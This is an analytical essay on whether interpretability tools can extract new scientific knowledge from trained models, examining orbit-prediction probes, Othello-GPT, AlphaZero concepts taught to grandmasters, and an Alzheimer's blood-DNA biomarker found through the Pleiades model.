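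The researchers used linear probes to look for the force in these networks, and also for the numbers that describe the shape and orientation of an ellipse. The best R² values were:

| Past positions visible | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network appears to calculate the force when given two positions, and to fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue the curve when given a hundred. The network given a hundred positions also predicts more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So developers who chose the most accurate predictor would have ended up with Kepler's account instead of Newton's. Kepler's account is true and would have been valuable to astronomers before him, but it doesn't explain why planets move as they do.

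The force on a planet depends on its distance from the sun, so almost anything that tracks the orbit will correlate with the force. Someone who probed the second network only for force might therefore have seen the two values of about 0.9 as a fairly good match and announced that the network had learned the law of gravity. Those values look poor only in comparison with 0.999, and nobody would have that comparison for an unknown law. Probes alone also can't establish that either network uses the information they find, however high the score.

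Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, added the physics more directly. They trained transformers to predict orbits and also to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The extra task improved the forecasts, even though the part of the network that output angular momentum was not used to make them. Across their experiments, though, models that output a physical quantity more accurately did not always make better long-range forecasts, which suggests that making knowledge easier to read and making predictions more accurate are partly separate goals.

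The extra task also requires somebody to know which quantity is conserved. Scientists exploring an unfamiliar field wouldn't know this, and if they did, they would have less need for microscope AI. Restricting how far back the network can look assumes only that the future depends on the recent past.

### A board that nobody showed the network

A test using the board game Othello was more encouraging. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs caught in a line between the new disc and another of the same colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, each given as a list of squares. The network was not given the board or the rules, and it was not rewarded for winning.

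After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memorisation can't explain this. The researchers trained another network without the quarter or so of games that began on square C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues then tried to read the position on the board from the activations, using probes that labelled each square black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time in every layer. Linear probes on a network with random weights were wrong about 27 per cent of the time, so training seemed to have added little. Probes with one nonlinear step brought the error down to 1.7 per cent on the trained network, but only to about 25 per cent on the random one. They concluded that Othello-GPT represented the board, but not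 in a simple linear form.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe could read an Othello board from a network's activations far more accurately when each disc was labelled as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With these labels, the probe was right 99.6 per cent of the time in the best layer, compared with at most about 75 per cent for black and white on the same network.

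The choice of labels matters because a linear probe can't work out a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let s be 1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when s × t is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, ps + qt + c, which would have to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. But the sums for the two black cases (s and t both 1, or both −1) add up to 2c, and so do the sums for the two white cases. No choice of weights works, because 2c would have to be both positive and negative.

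The linear probe had missed knowledge that was in the model. Li and colleagues knew all the rules of Othello but still probed for the board state in terms the network didn't use. Researchers studying cells or the climate would have far more possible descriptions to choose from and no way to look up the right one.

Both teams also checked whether the network used its representation of the board. They changed its activations so that one disc appeared to have switched sides, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without this change, the predictions contained an average of 2.7 errors per position. Li and colleagues' method reduced this to 0.12, and Nanda and colleagues reached 0.10 by adding a single direction to the activations in each layer. The board representation passed this test, which has not yet been done for the orbit probe results.

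Nanda and colleagues also confirmed part of the mechanism from the weights. When a player plays on a square, attention heads in the first layer pass this information to later positions in the game. The direction they write in is nearly opposite to the probe's direction for "empty", with an average cosine similarity of −0.86 (−1 would be exactly opposite). However, the probe's direction came from activations, so this discovery did not rely on the weights alone.

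### Later qualifications

Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board doesn't fully explain its predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the network often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Late in the game few squares are empty, and most of those are legal moves, so the network may not need the full board to predict them. Altering the board representation still changed its predictions in these positions, which suggests that it uses more than one method. Other researchers have found evidence that the network assembles the board from many independent rules, each covering a small area, rather than from one compact procedure.

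Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained models on a few examples, and checked whether the models gave the same label to different orders of play that lead to the same board. They scored this from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), and gave a separate score for treating different boards differently. The transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62. One that had not been trained on the game did no worse, with 0.71 and 0.84. In the four other types of network, learning Othello improved the score for identical boards but lowered it for different ones.

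Part of the reason is that the trained networks tended to treat different boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both. One model had been trained to predict legal moves, which does not require telling such boards apart. When it was trained further to draw the board, it put some discs in the wrong place, but exactly the same moves were legal on its drawing as on the real board.

This doesn't contradict the probe results, because a network can use a representation to make predictions without relying on it to learn something new. Training on the game also helped the transformer with another task. When Vafa and colleagues trained it to report which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for a transformer that started from random weights.

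Most of this work concerns one small network, but the finding may also hold for other models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven types of language model on the game, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reported further evidence that such models learn the board.

### Grading a dictionary of features

The probes for Othello worked because researchers could label every square. Sparse autoencoders are meant to work without labels, which makes them more relevant to unknown knowledge but harder to evaluate. With board games, researchers can train an autoencoder without labels and then use the labels to check what it found.

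*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) tested autoencoders on networks trained on chess and Othello, where the state of the board was already known. It measured how well individual features match facts about the board, and how well the board can be reconstructed from the features together. The features did well on both measures for both games. Autoencoders trained on a network with random weights did very poorly, so the success depended on what the network had learned from the games. That comparison is worth making every time, because an autoencoder will produce a dictionary from any activations, including those of a network that has learned nothing. The tests also revealed differences in quality between autoencoders that the usual measures, which don't use labels, did not show.

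Still, the researchers knew in advance which facts to look for. A high score means that the dictionary contains the right features, but a person who had never heard of Othello might not be able to pick them out and realize that the network had learned a board game.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a less favourable result in March 2025. It compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes at recognising harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike those used to train the detectors. The probes did better, and the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, although it kept them as one of its tools. The comparison suits probes, which need labelled examples, because people can label harmful intent. But a sparse autoencoder that loses information about a familiar property may well lose information about unfamiliar ones too, and nobody could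 train a probe to detect that loss without knowing what to label.

Dictionaries also change between training runs, as Barez and colleagues report. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Gerasimov and others, which found that individual features can be unstable from run to run while the subspaces they occupy stay the same. This makes the problem look more manageable. Two cartographers could similarly describe the same flat surface using different axes, one measuring positions along north and east and the other along north-east and south-east. If features behave like this, a biologist shouldn't treat a single feature as a newly discovered category just because it has a neat description. It would be safer to start with the group of features that spans the same subspace in every run.

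### Whether the tools explain the model or the world

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue from results like these, in *From Observation to Insight*, that interpretability explains the model and not the world. Scientists who use it hope that the model's internal computations reflect the mechanisms that produced the data, but ordinary training rewards only accurate predictions. If an ellipse or a collection of shortcuts predicts well enough, training does not favor a deeper law, and no tool can extract a law the model did not learn.

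Posner and colleagues base their argument on a distinction from the philosophy of science between predicting and explaining. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. Both calculations give correct predictions, but only the height explains the shadow. Training a network to fill in missing measurements would not favour either direction. They therefore want training itself to encourage networks to organise their knowledge into mechanisms, meaning a set of things and a rule for how those things change. A good mechanism would be reusable, as Newton's law of gravitation is for planets, moons and falling apples.

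They present Vafa and colleagues' study as the starkest evidence for this view, and say that the main obstacle is often the model itself rather than the difficulty of interpreting it. That is probably right for the orbital model, although the study relied on further training and didn't examine the model's internals. Liu and colleagues' work also supports them, since Newton's force became clearly readable only after a change to the network's design. They also mention single-cell models, whose attention patterns seem to reflect which genes are active together rather than which genes control others.

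But their claim that explanatory structure can't simply be extracted after training is too strong as a general rule. Othello-GPT learned to represent the board from lists of moves, though it was trained only to predict, and the small network that adds numbers modulo 113 learned a method that researchers could extract and verify. Training a model to predict seems to produce the underlying structure when that structure is the easiest way to predict well, but researchers can't know in advance whether this will happen.

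Changing the training can be compatible with microscope AI. The networks of Liu and colleagues still only predict, and a short memory doesn't make them more like agents. But in their experiments, the change that made the force readable also made the forecasts worse.

Hu and colleagues offer a less demanding answer to the same problem, though not as a direct reply. They agree that researchers cannot assume a model's mechanism matches the world's. They treat the mechanism as a hypothesis, which researchers should make precise enough to test with new data or experiments, if possible without using the model.

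Before that, researchers have to establish what the model is doing, and Hu and colleagues warn that even an intervention can mislead them. In one of their examples, from neuroscience, suddenly silencing a region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song immediately, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the song eventually recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbed other parts of the brain that depend on the region, so it exaggerated the region's own role. Similarly, the size of an intervention's effect on a neural network doesn't establish the function of the part that was altered.

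The advice works well against false discoveries about planets. A formula for gravity that leaves out distance would fail as soon as someone compared two planets at different distances from the sun. The hypothesis that orbits are ellipses would keep passing tests because it is correct, even if nobody yet knew why orbits are elliptical. A correct hypothesis about the world is useful whether it came from the model's real method or from a correlation that the model doesn't use, so independent tests make that distinction less important.

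Experiments can't help recover knowledge that no one has stated as a hypothesis. No experiment on real planets would have recovered Newton's law from a network that had learned only to fit ellipses. If researchers had stopped after the first linear probes of Othello-GPT, they would have had no board representation to test.

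## Chess players taught from the inside of AlphaZero

Researchers could check what the networks for orbits and Othello had learned because they already knew the rules. In chess, researchers can test whether a program has something to teach without already knowing what it is. The best programs play far better than any person, so if a strong player can learn something new from the inside of a program, the player should begin to find good moves they used to miss. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried this with AlphaZero and four of the world's best players.

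Like AlphaGo Zero and Leela, AlphaZero combines a network with a search, and it learned entirely by playing against itself. For each position, the network gives every legal move a probability and estimates the result of the game. Training pushed the probabilities towards the moves the search favoured and the estimates towards the actual results of the games.

### Human ideas in a self-taught program

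The first study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), looked for chess concepts that people already knew. The researchers trained linear probes to read these concepts from the network's activations. Some were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others, such as king safety, came from formulas that programmers had written for Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. They trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer, using positions from human games, and repeated this for versions of the network saved during a million training steps.

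Probes could detect many human chess concepts in the finished network, though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. For most concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. They also did poorly on the untrained network and on the raw description of the board, so the improvement came from what the network had learned.

McGrath and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicted the network's estimate of the result from how many more of each kind of piece one side had. After 128,000 training steps, the weights in the formula were close to the values that chess books give the pieces. Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, compared games between early versions of AlphaZero and concluded that it first learned what the pieces are worth and later learned to judge attacks on the king. The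 formulas fitted to the network's estimates showed much the same order.

Human concepts explained less about the later part of the network. The probes' accuracy usually stopped improving about halfway through the 20 main layers, and most of the patterns that another method found in later layers remained unexplained. As AlphaZero grew stronger, Stockfish's score for threats became harder to read from the network. The network might have replaced the human idea with a better one, or stored the same idea in a form that linear probes can't detect.

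A further difficulty is that AlphaZero's preferences can differ between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two replies that many strong players consider equally good. Two of four trained networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two strongly preferred the alternative. Someone who studied only one of these networks might mistake an accident of its training for a fact about chess. The study ended with the question of whether people could "go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new".

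### A direction that separates good lines from bad

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, took up that question in a preprint. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). It defines a concept as a unit of knowledge and represents it as a direction v in the activations of one layer. To find such directions without human labels, the researchers used AlphaZero's search. For any position, the search produces a preferred line of play and others that it rates lower. The researchers ran the network on the positions along a better and a worse line and looked for a direction that satisfied

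v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after t moves of the better line and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of the worse one. From all the directions that fit, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which sets most entries to zero.

Suppose a layer has three neurons. After one move, the activations on the better line minus those on the worse line are (0.5, 1, −1). After two moves, the difference is (0.5, −1, 1). The direction must score the better line at least one point higher both times, because without a margin a direction of all zeros would qualify. The smallest solution is (2, 0, 0). Only the first neuron is useful, because the second and third are each more active on the worse line once.

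When the point of a plan was to prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally. They also added worse lines that branched off after the first move, the second and so on, to reduce the number of directions that fit by accident. But one of the layers they used has 16,384 numbers per position, and a few lines of play give far fewer conditions than that, so some direction will almost always satisfy those conditions. Finding a direction is therefore hardly evidence that it means anything, and the method depends on the steps that follow.

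### Selecting concepts to teach

Schut and colleagues started from positions in AlphaZero's games where two late versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale that rates chess players, so the stronger one would score about 61 per cent against the weaker. AlphaZero probably learned the ideas that decide such positions late in its training.

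The researchers then tested whether each concept was teachable. They collected other positions, called prototypes, in which the better line also scored higher along the same direction. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of the prototypes. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

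For comparison, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students trained on prototypes improved more, and for some concepts 50 passes over a small set of prototypes had the same effect as tens of thousands of steps of ordinary training. But the prototype students also did better when tested on random positions. The prototypes seem to have been good teaching material in general, so the students' progress can't all be due to one specific concept.

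A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran the network on positions from grandmasters' games and on positions from AlphaZero's games, and found the main directions along which the activations varied in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from both sets of directions:

novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games)

If the human directions leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.20, the novelty score is 0.10. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every number of directions tested. This filter removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts left after the first stage. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both stages.

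The novelty score is weaker evidence of novelty than its name suggests. The concepts came from AlphaZero's own games, so directions from those games had a built-in advantage. A direction can also be rare in human games because people seldom reach the positions where it appears, even if they would understand them.

Schut and colleagues offer a broader measurement as evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge people lack. In one late layer, the activations from its games varied along 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games. The comparison used the same number of positions from each source, and the raw board descriptions from AlphaZero's games were slightly less varied than those from human games. A larger or more varied set of positions therefore doesn't explain the difference, but more varied activations don't necessarily mean more knowledge.

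### Four grandmasters and their scores

The final judges were four grandmasters, whom Schut and colleagues describe as current and former world champions. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with no overlap between players, in three phases:

1. The player chose a move in four positions for each concept.
2. The player studied the same positions together with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
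3. The player chose moves in new positions for the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers randomly assigned positions to the first and last phases and never gave the players labels for the concepts.

| Player | Correct before study | Correct after study | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 points |
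| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 points |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 points |

(The journal article gives player 4's gain as 6 points, which doesn't match its own counts.) Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One of the published positions shows the kind of problem the players faced. On White's ninth move, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move, while AlphaZero moved it to g5. If Black attacks the bishop by playing a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

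A few moves later, White lets Black take the queen for only a knight and a bishop, giving up nine points for six by the usual count. White still stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would be lost if the pawn were not there. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but people don't normally do it to prepare a queen sacrifice that pays off only in the long run.

In another position for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move on move 21. Five moves later in the published line, it gives up a pawn directly in front of its own king to open the position. The grandmaster who studied this concept called the pawn move "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four positions before studying the solutions and solved two of the four new ones afterwards.

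### What the scores can support

Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger study. They also report that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. But that standard error is too small for the published counts. If scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, not seven. That is still some evidence of a real improvement, though even this calculation treats concepts taught to the same player as independent.

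If the players had not improved and each score had been equally likely to go up or down, all four would have gone up one time in 16. Much of the evidence comes from player 1. If this player could have solved the same five puzzles all along, the chance that the random allocation put all five in the last phase would be about 2 per cent. The other three players together went from 33 to 49 per cent, which could easily be luck.

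The lack of a control group is a bigger problem than luck. The student networks had a comparison, but nobody gave grandmasters random AlphaZero positions to study, or tested them twice with no study in between. Players may improve at unusual puzzles simply by doing a dozen of them. They may also learn a general lesson from the solutions, such as to distrust the first natural move and look for a quiet one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility but think it is less likely with elite players, who routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. That is harder to believe of a player who missed all 12 positions at first, though it may be true of elite players on average.

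A fairer test would give half of the players AlphaZero's solutions for one set of concepts and the other half its solutions for another, then test everyone on both. Players who improved only on the set they had studied would have learned something specific to those concepts, while players who improved equally on both sets would have learned how this kind of puzzle works.

### Moves or concepts

The players saw only positions and AlphaZero's continuations, not the direction in the activations or any description of it. The continuations are outputs of the program, and the players had to accept them as correct, so the teaching was not done "without running it", even in the loose sense. Anyone with access to AlphaZero could produce a lesson of the same form by using it to find the best line in some difficult positions. Players had already drawn lessons by hand from its published games.

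The researchers used information from inside the network to choose and group the positions. This could be valuable, because a teacher who puts together four examples of one idea saves the student a lot of work. But players who didn't know which positions belonged together had to work out the groups themselves, from only four examples of each. The experiment doesn't show that AlphaZero's grouping taught them more than an equally difficult mixture of positions would have.

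It is also hard to say what the players learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the queen sacrifice as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That description would fit many good chess moves, and they admit that it isn't immediately clear what the concept's positions have in common. To find out more, they built a graph linking AlphaZero's concepts to human ones, which connected this concept with gaining space and recapturing pieces. They consider the graph only a starting point.

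If the players did learn the concept, they learned it through examples and practice, without an explicit explanation. That can be enough for playing chess, where a reliable program can check every answer. It would be much less useful to a hospital that wanted to know why a treatment works, or to anyone who had to check a finding before acting on it.

The experiment provides no evidence for the first step of microscope AI, since AlphaZero would fail Hubinger's check immediately. The method even depends on AlphaZero's search to identify the better and worse lines of play. A network that predicts text or the behaviour of cells has no such record of rejected plans, so researchers would need some other contrast to find concepts in it.

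### Knowing everything a Go program knows

Four players learned something about at most 13 concepts. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, once set a far more ambitious goal for people to know everything about Go that the best Go program knows. Filan expected this to take at least ten person-years and didn't claim it was clearly realistic, but argued that heroic efforts sometimes succeed.

One critic doubted that the goal made sense for every kind of knowledge, since an athlete's instincts, for example, may be impossible to turn into a set of statements. Filan replied that the statements could be as plain as "it's a good idea to do x in case y". The critic thought this came close to reviving the old style of AI, in which programmers tried to write knowledge as explicit rules. The grandmasters' experience gives the critic some support, because they seem to have learned something from examples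 that neither they nor the researchers could state as a rule.

Another complication is that a program can do more computation than a person. In an extreme case, the best Go program might start out knowing nothing, train itself for a million years and then play. Filan's answer was to ask what a program knows at each point in its computation. AlphaZero poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because its chess moves come from both the network and the search. A grandmaster could understand every idea in the network and still miss a move that only a long calculation reveals, and the scores don't distinguish this from failing to understand an idea.

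A more general objection is that any useful network will always contain more than a person understands, and that the part they don't understand matters. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher better known as davidad, shared this intuition and suggested two ways around it.

One option is to have a computer program prove properties of the whole network, including the parts that nobody understands. People would then need to understand only the program that checks the proof. This could in principle help with the first step of microscope AI, where the size objection is most damaging because an unexamined part of the network might contain a search. But a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and there is not yet an exact definition of "no optimisation".

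Davidad also suggests letting learned knowledge affect the world only through human understanding. People would keep the parts of a network's knowledge that they fully understand and discard the rest. Davidad thinks this is probably feasible for world models but not for policies. In Go, for example, the rules are simple, but the best way to play can be far beyond anything people understand.

In chess, the world model is the rules, which the grandmasters already knew. AlphaZero could therefore teach them only about policy, or how to choose moves, which is where davidad expects human understanding to fall short. After studying, the four players still got more than half of the new positions wrong. Their gains suggest that people can learn parts of a policy that is better than their own, but don't contradict the view that they can't learn all of it.

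The second step of microscope AI doesn't require people to understand the whole network. A chess player benefits from a single good idea, and a biologist could use one new fact about cells even if the rest of the network stayed obscure. A world model may also be harder to understand fully than the example of Go suggests, because living cells, unlike Go, have no short list of rules. If people keep only what they can understand, they may discard the unfamiliar patterns that made the network worth studying.

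## Biological findings drawn from inside scientific models

Biology should suit microscope AI better than chess does. Biologists have far more measurements of cells, genomes and proteins than anyone can read, and don't know most of the rules behind them. They can also use laboratory experiments to test a hypothesis drawn from a model, so they don't have to trust the model itself.

Four questions help to judge the findings so far. They are whether the finding was new, whether it came from the model's internals, whether anyone tested it outside the model, and whether an ordinary analysis of the same data would have found it. The last is easy to forget, but if a simple count would have revealed a finding, the network contributed little, even if the finding is true, new and visible inside it.

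### DNA fragments in the blood

The fullest example is *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, which concerns a possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published it in January 2026 with Prima Mente, which builds AI models of biology.

Dying cells release DNA into the blood, where it circulates as short fragments called cell-free DNA. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes. According to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations*, about 147 base pairs (letters of DNA) wrap around the core of each spool, and another protein holds about 20 more. These proteins shield the DNA from the enzymes that cut it, so the most common fragment in blood plasma is about 167 base pairs long. Fragments also carry methyl groups,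 chemical tags whose pattern differs between cell types.

Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token represents either a DNA letter or a methyl group. The model learned first to predict the next token and then to reconstruct sequences. Neither task involves a diagnosis, so Pleiades is the kind of predictive model that microscope AI requires, although no one has reported checking it for a learned optimiser.

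Prima Mente used the diagnoses to train a second network. The data came from the blood of 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's. The patients and healthy controls were well matched for age and sex. The researchers kept only fragments from parts of the genome where methylation differs between relevant cell types. Pleiades turned each fragment into a list of numbers. The second network combined these lists into a description of each region of the genome, combined those descriptions into one for each person, and predicted whether that person had the disease.

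### From nine features to eleven measurements

Goodfire trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades and found that the probes could read a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately. To find out which information the diagnosis relied on, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and then used gradient attribution, which estimates how much a prediction would change if a feature became slightly stronger. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This result was surprising because earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's to methylation and not to length.

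The team also plotted the activations in three dimensions. Fragments of increasing length formed a U-shaped curve that bent differently near some biologically important lengths. This only weakly supports the finding, partly because the post describes the curvature near 167 base pairs as a minimum in one place and a peak in another.

The researchers then built a much simpler classifier that did not use Pleiades. For each of 354 regions, they calculated seven summaries of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than a nucleosome core, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They replaced each value with its rank among the same person's regions to reduce the effect of differences in laboratory handling. For example, if three regions have median lengths of 160, 165 and 170, and rough handling shortens every fragment by 5, the ranks stay the same.

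They drew 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the eleven measurements that proved useful in at least 90 of the resamples. A logistic regression, which uses the same formula as a probe, combined these measurements into one score.

Anyone with the right sequencing data could calculate the eleven measurements without Pleiades, so this is a good illustration of the second step of microscope AI. But it counts as microscope AI only if "without running it" is read loosely, because the probes, the autoencoder and the attribution all required forward passes.

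### What an AUROC of 0.78 means

Goodfire reports its results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen person with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

Suppose three patients have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two healthy people have scores of 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a patient with a healthy person, and the patient scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC isn't the share of people the classifier diagnoses correctly, which also depends on the cut-off doctors choose.

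The team tested its classifiers on 25 people from a separate cohort, OPTIMA. They differed from the first group mainly in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them, and possibly in how laboratories had handled their samples. For comparison, the team built classifiers the same way from methylation and from estimates of how much DNA came from each cell type.

| Measurements used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
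|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The intervals are wide because the test included only 25 people. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's and 13 didn't, for example, there would be 156 pairs, and each patient would appear in 13 of them. If one patient's score fell from the top of the list to the bottom, the AUROC would fall by 0.08.

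Fragment length might therefore be an excellent marker of Alzheimer's or barely better than chance. The results also don't establish that it is better than methylation, since the interval for methylation reaches 0.79. Both classifiers were tested on the same 25 people, so a direct comparison might be more precise than two separate intervals, but Goodfire reports only the separate intervals. The rise from 0.78 to 0.84 when the team combined the measurements could easily be due to chance.

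The choice of measurements adds to the uncertainty. If none of the 2,478 candidates had anything to do with Alzheimer's, about 25 would still pass a test with a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Resampling doesn't remove this problem, because every resample comes from the same 81 people. Most of the evidence that the eleven measurements aren't flukes therefore comes from the 25 people in the second cohort.

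### Other reasons for short fragments

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect the disease or some other difference between the patients and the controls. Blood handling could be one such difference. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, warn that the type of collection tube, the delay before processing and the storage temperature can affect measurements of cell-free DNA. In one common type of tube, a delay increases the amount of DNA from white blood cells.

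Ranking the regions corrects for changes that affect all fragments equally, but extra DNA from white blood cells would change some regions more than others. The classifier relies partly on regions associated with immune cells. If laboratories processed the patients' blood later than the controls', the classifier might have learned to detect the delay.

The second cohort makes it less likely that a quirk of the Oxford samples explains the finding. Medication, other illnesses, or another difference that recurs whenever researchers compare Alzheimer's patients with healthy people could still explain it.

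Goodfire also tested its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where the AUROC was 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62). The team takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, which would be valuable because doctors need to tell the two diseases apart. But a confounder present in both Alzheimer's cohorts and absent from the Parkinson's data could also explain the result.

### Whether anyone needed Pleiades

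Fragment length is one of the easiest features of cell-free DNA to measure. The review by Liu and colleagues traces the term "fragmentomics", meaning the study of fragment patterns, to a 2012 patent based on the shorter fragments in cancer patients' blood. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) compared fragments from 48 stroke patients with those from 20 healthy people. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* used inexpensive sequencing of 1,446 people and found altered fragment patterns in vascular, neurologic and inflammatory diseases.

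Goodfire says that nobody had systematically applied fragmentomics to Alzheimer's, so the specific finding may well be new. But Alzheimer's was an obvious disease to try next. The procedure that selected the eleven measurements doesn't use Pleiades, and anyone who had run it on length, methylation and cell types would have got the same results table. The model contributed a reason to look at length first. Goodfire claims little more than this, calling the contribution "hypothesis triage". Such a tool would be much more useful in a field with thousands of plausible signals than in one with a handful.

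It is also unclear how much of the finding was inside the predictive model. Pleiades had learned to represent fragment length, but the second network learned the link between length and Alzheimer's from 81 labelled people. Someone who studied Pleiades alone would have had no reason to connect length with the disease. Microscope AI is supposed to draw on what a model has learned from an enormous amount of data, but here the medically interesting part came from a small dataset.

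No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. Goodfire says validation in larger cohorts is under way. The biotechnology magazine GEN repeats the claim about fragments and reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with a success rate of 89 per cent, or 97 per cent when combined with protein markers. Those figures are for Pleiades itself, not for the eleven measurements. GEN also reports that Prima Mente is using the model in a clinical study at 15 UK sites, which may eventually provide better evidence. The conference paper *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* reports that the largest of three versions of Pleiades did best on tasks such as predicting regulatory elements, but this result has little bearing on Alzheimer's.

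Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Prima Mente is developing the diagnostic model, and Goodfire sells the kind of analysis that produced the finding. Goodfire has also announced a genomics collaboration with Mayo Clinic, which has a financial interest in the technology. These interests don't make the study wrong, and its authors are open about its limits, but a replication by researchers with no financial interest would be more useful than another analysis of the same people.

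### A map of blood cells from scGPT

The Alzheimer's team used a model to decide what to measure. In a March 2026 paper, Kendiukhov instead tried to extract a working algorithm from scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Blood cells develop from stem cells through a series of intermediate stages, which biologists have charted. Kendiukhov found that scGPT contains an arrangement of blood cells, in roughly eight to ten dimensions, that resembles such a chart.

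Two AI programs made the initial discovery. One proposed and tested patterns that might exist in scGPT, and the other rejected those with weak evidence. They went through dozens of possibilities before the blood-cell pattern passed every test. A search of that size is likely to turn up some matches by chance, so the later checks on other data are more informative than the first success.

Kendiukhov then extracted the algorithm in three stages:

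1. Export a matrix from each of the model's attention heads and average the matrices over the early, middle and late layers. For a cell whose 1,200 gene activities form the list x, calculate xA_early − xA_middle and xA_middle − xA_late. This gives 2,400 numbers, which are meant to capture how the cell's representation changes from layer to layer.
2. Train a small adaptor to compress these into ten numbers, so that the distance between two cells matches the number of steps between their types on the chart.
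3. Train a simple readout for each task, such as telling two types of cell apart.

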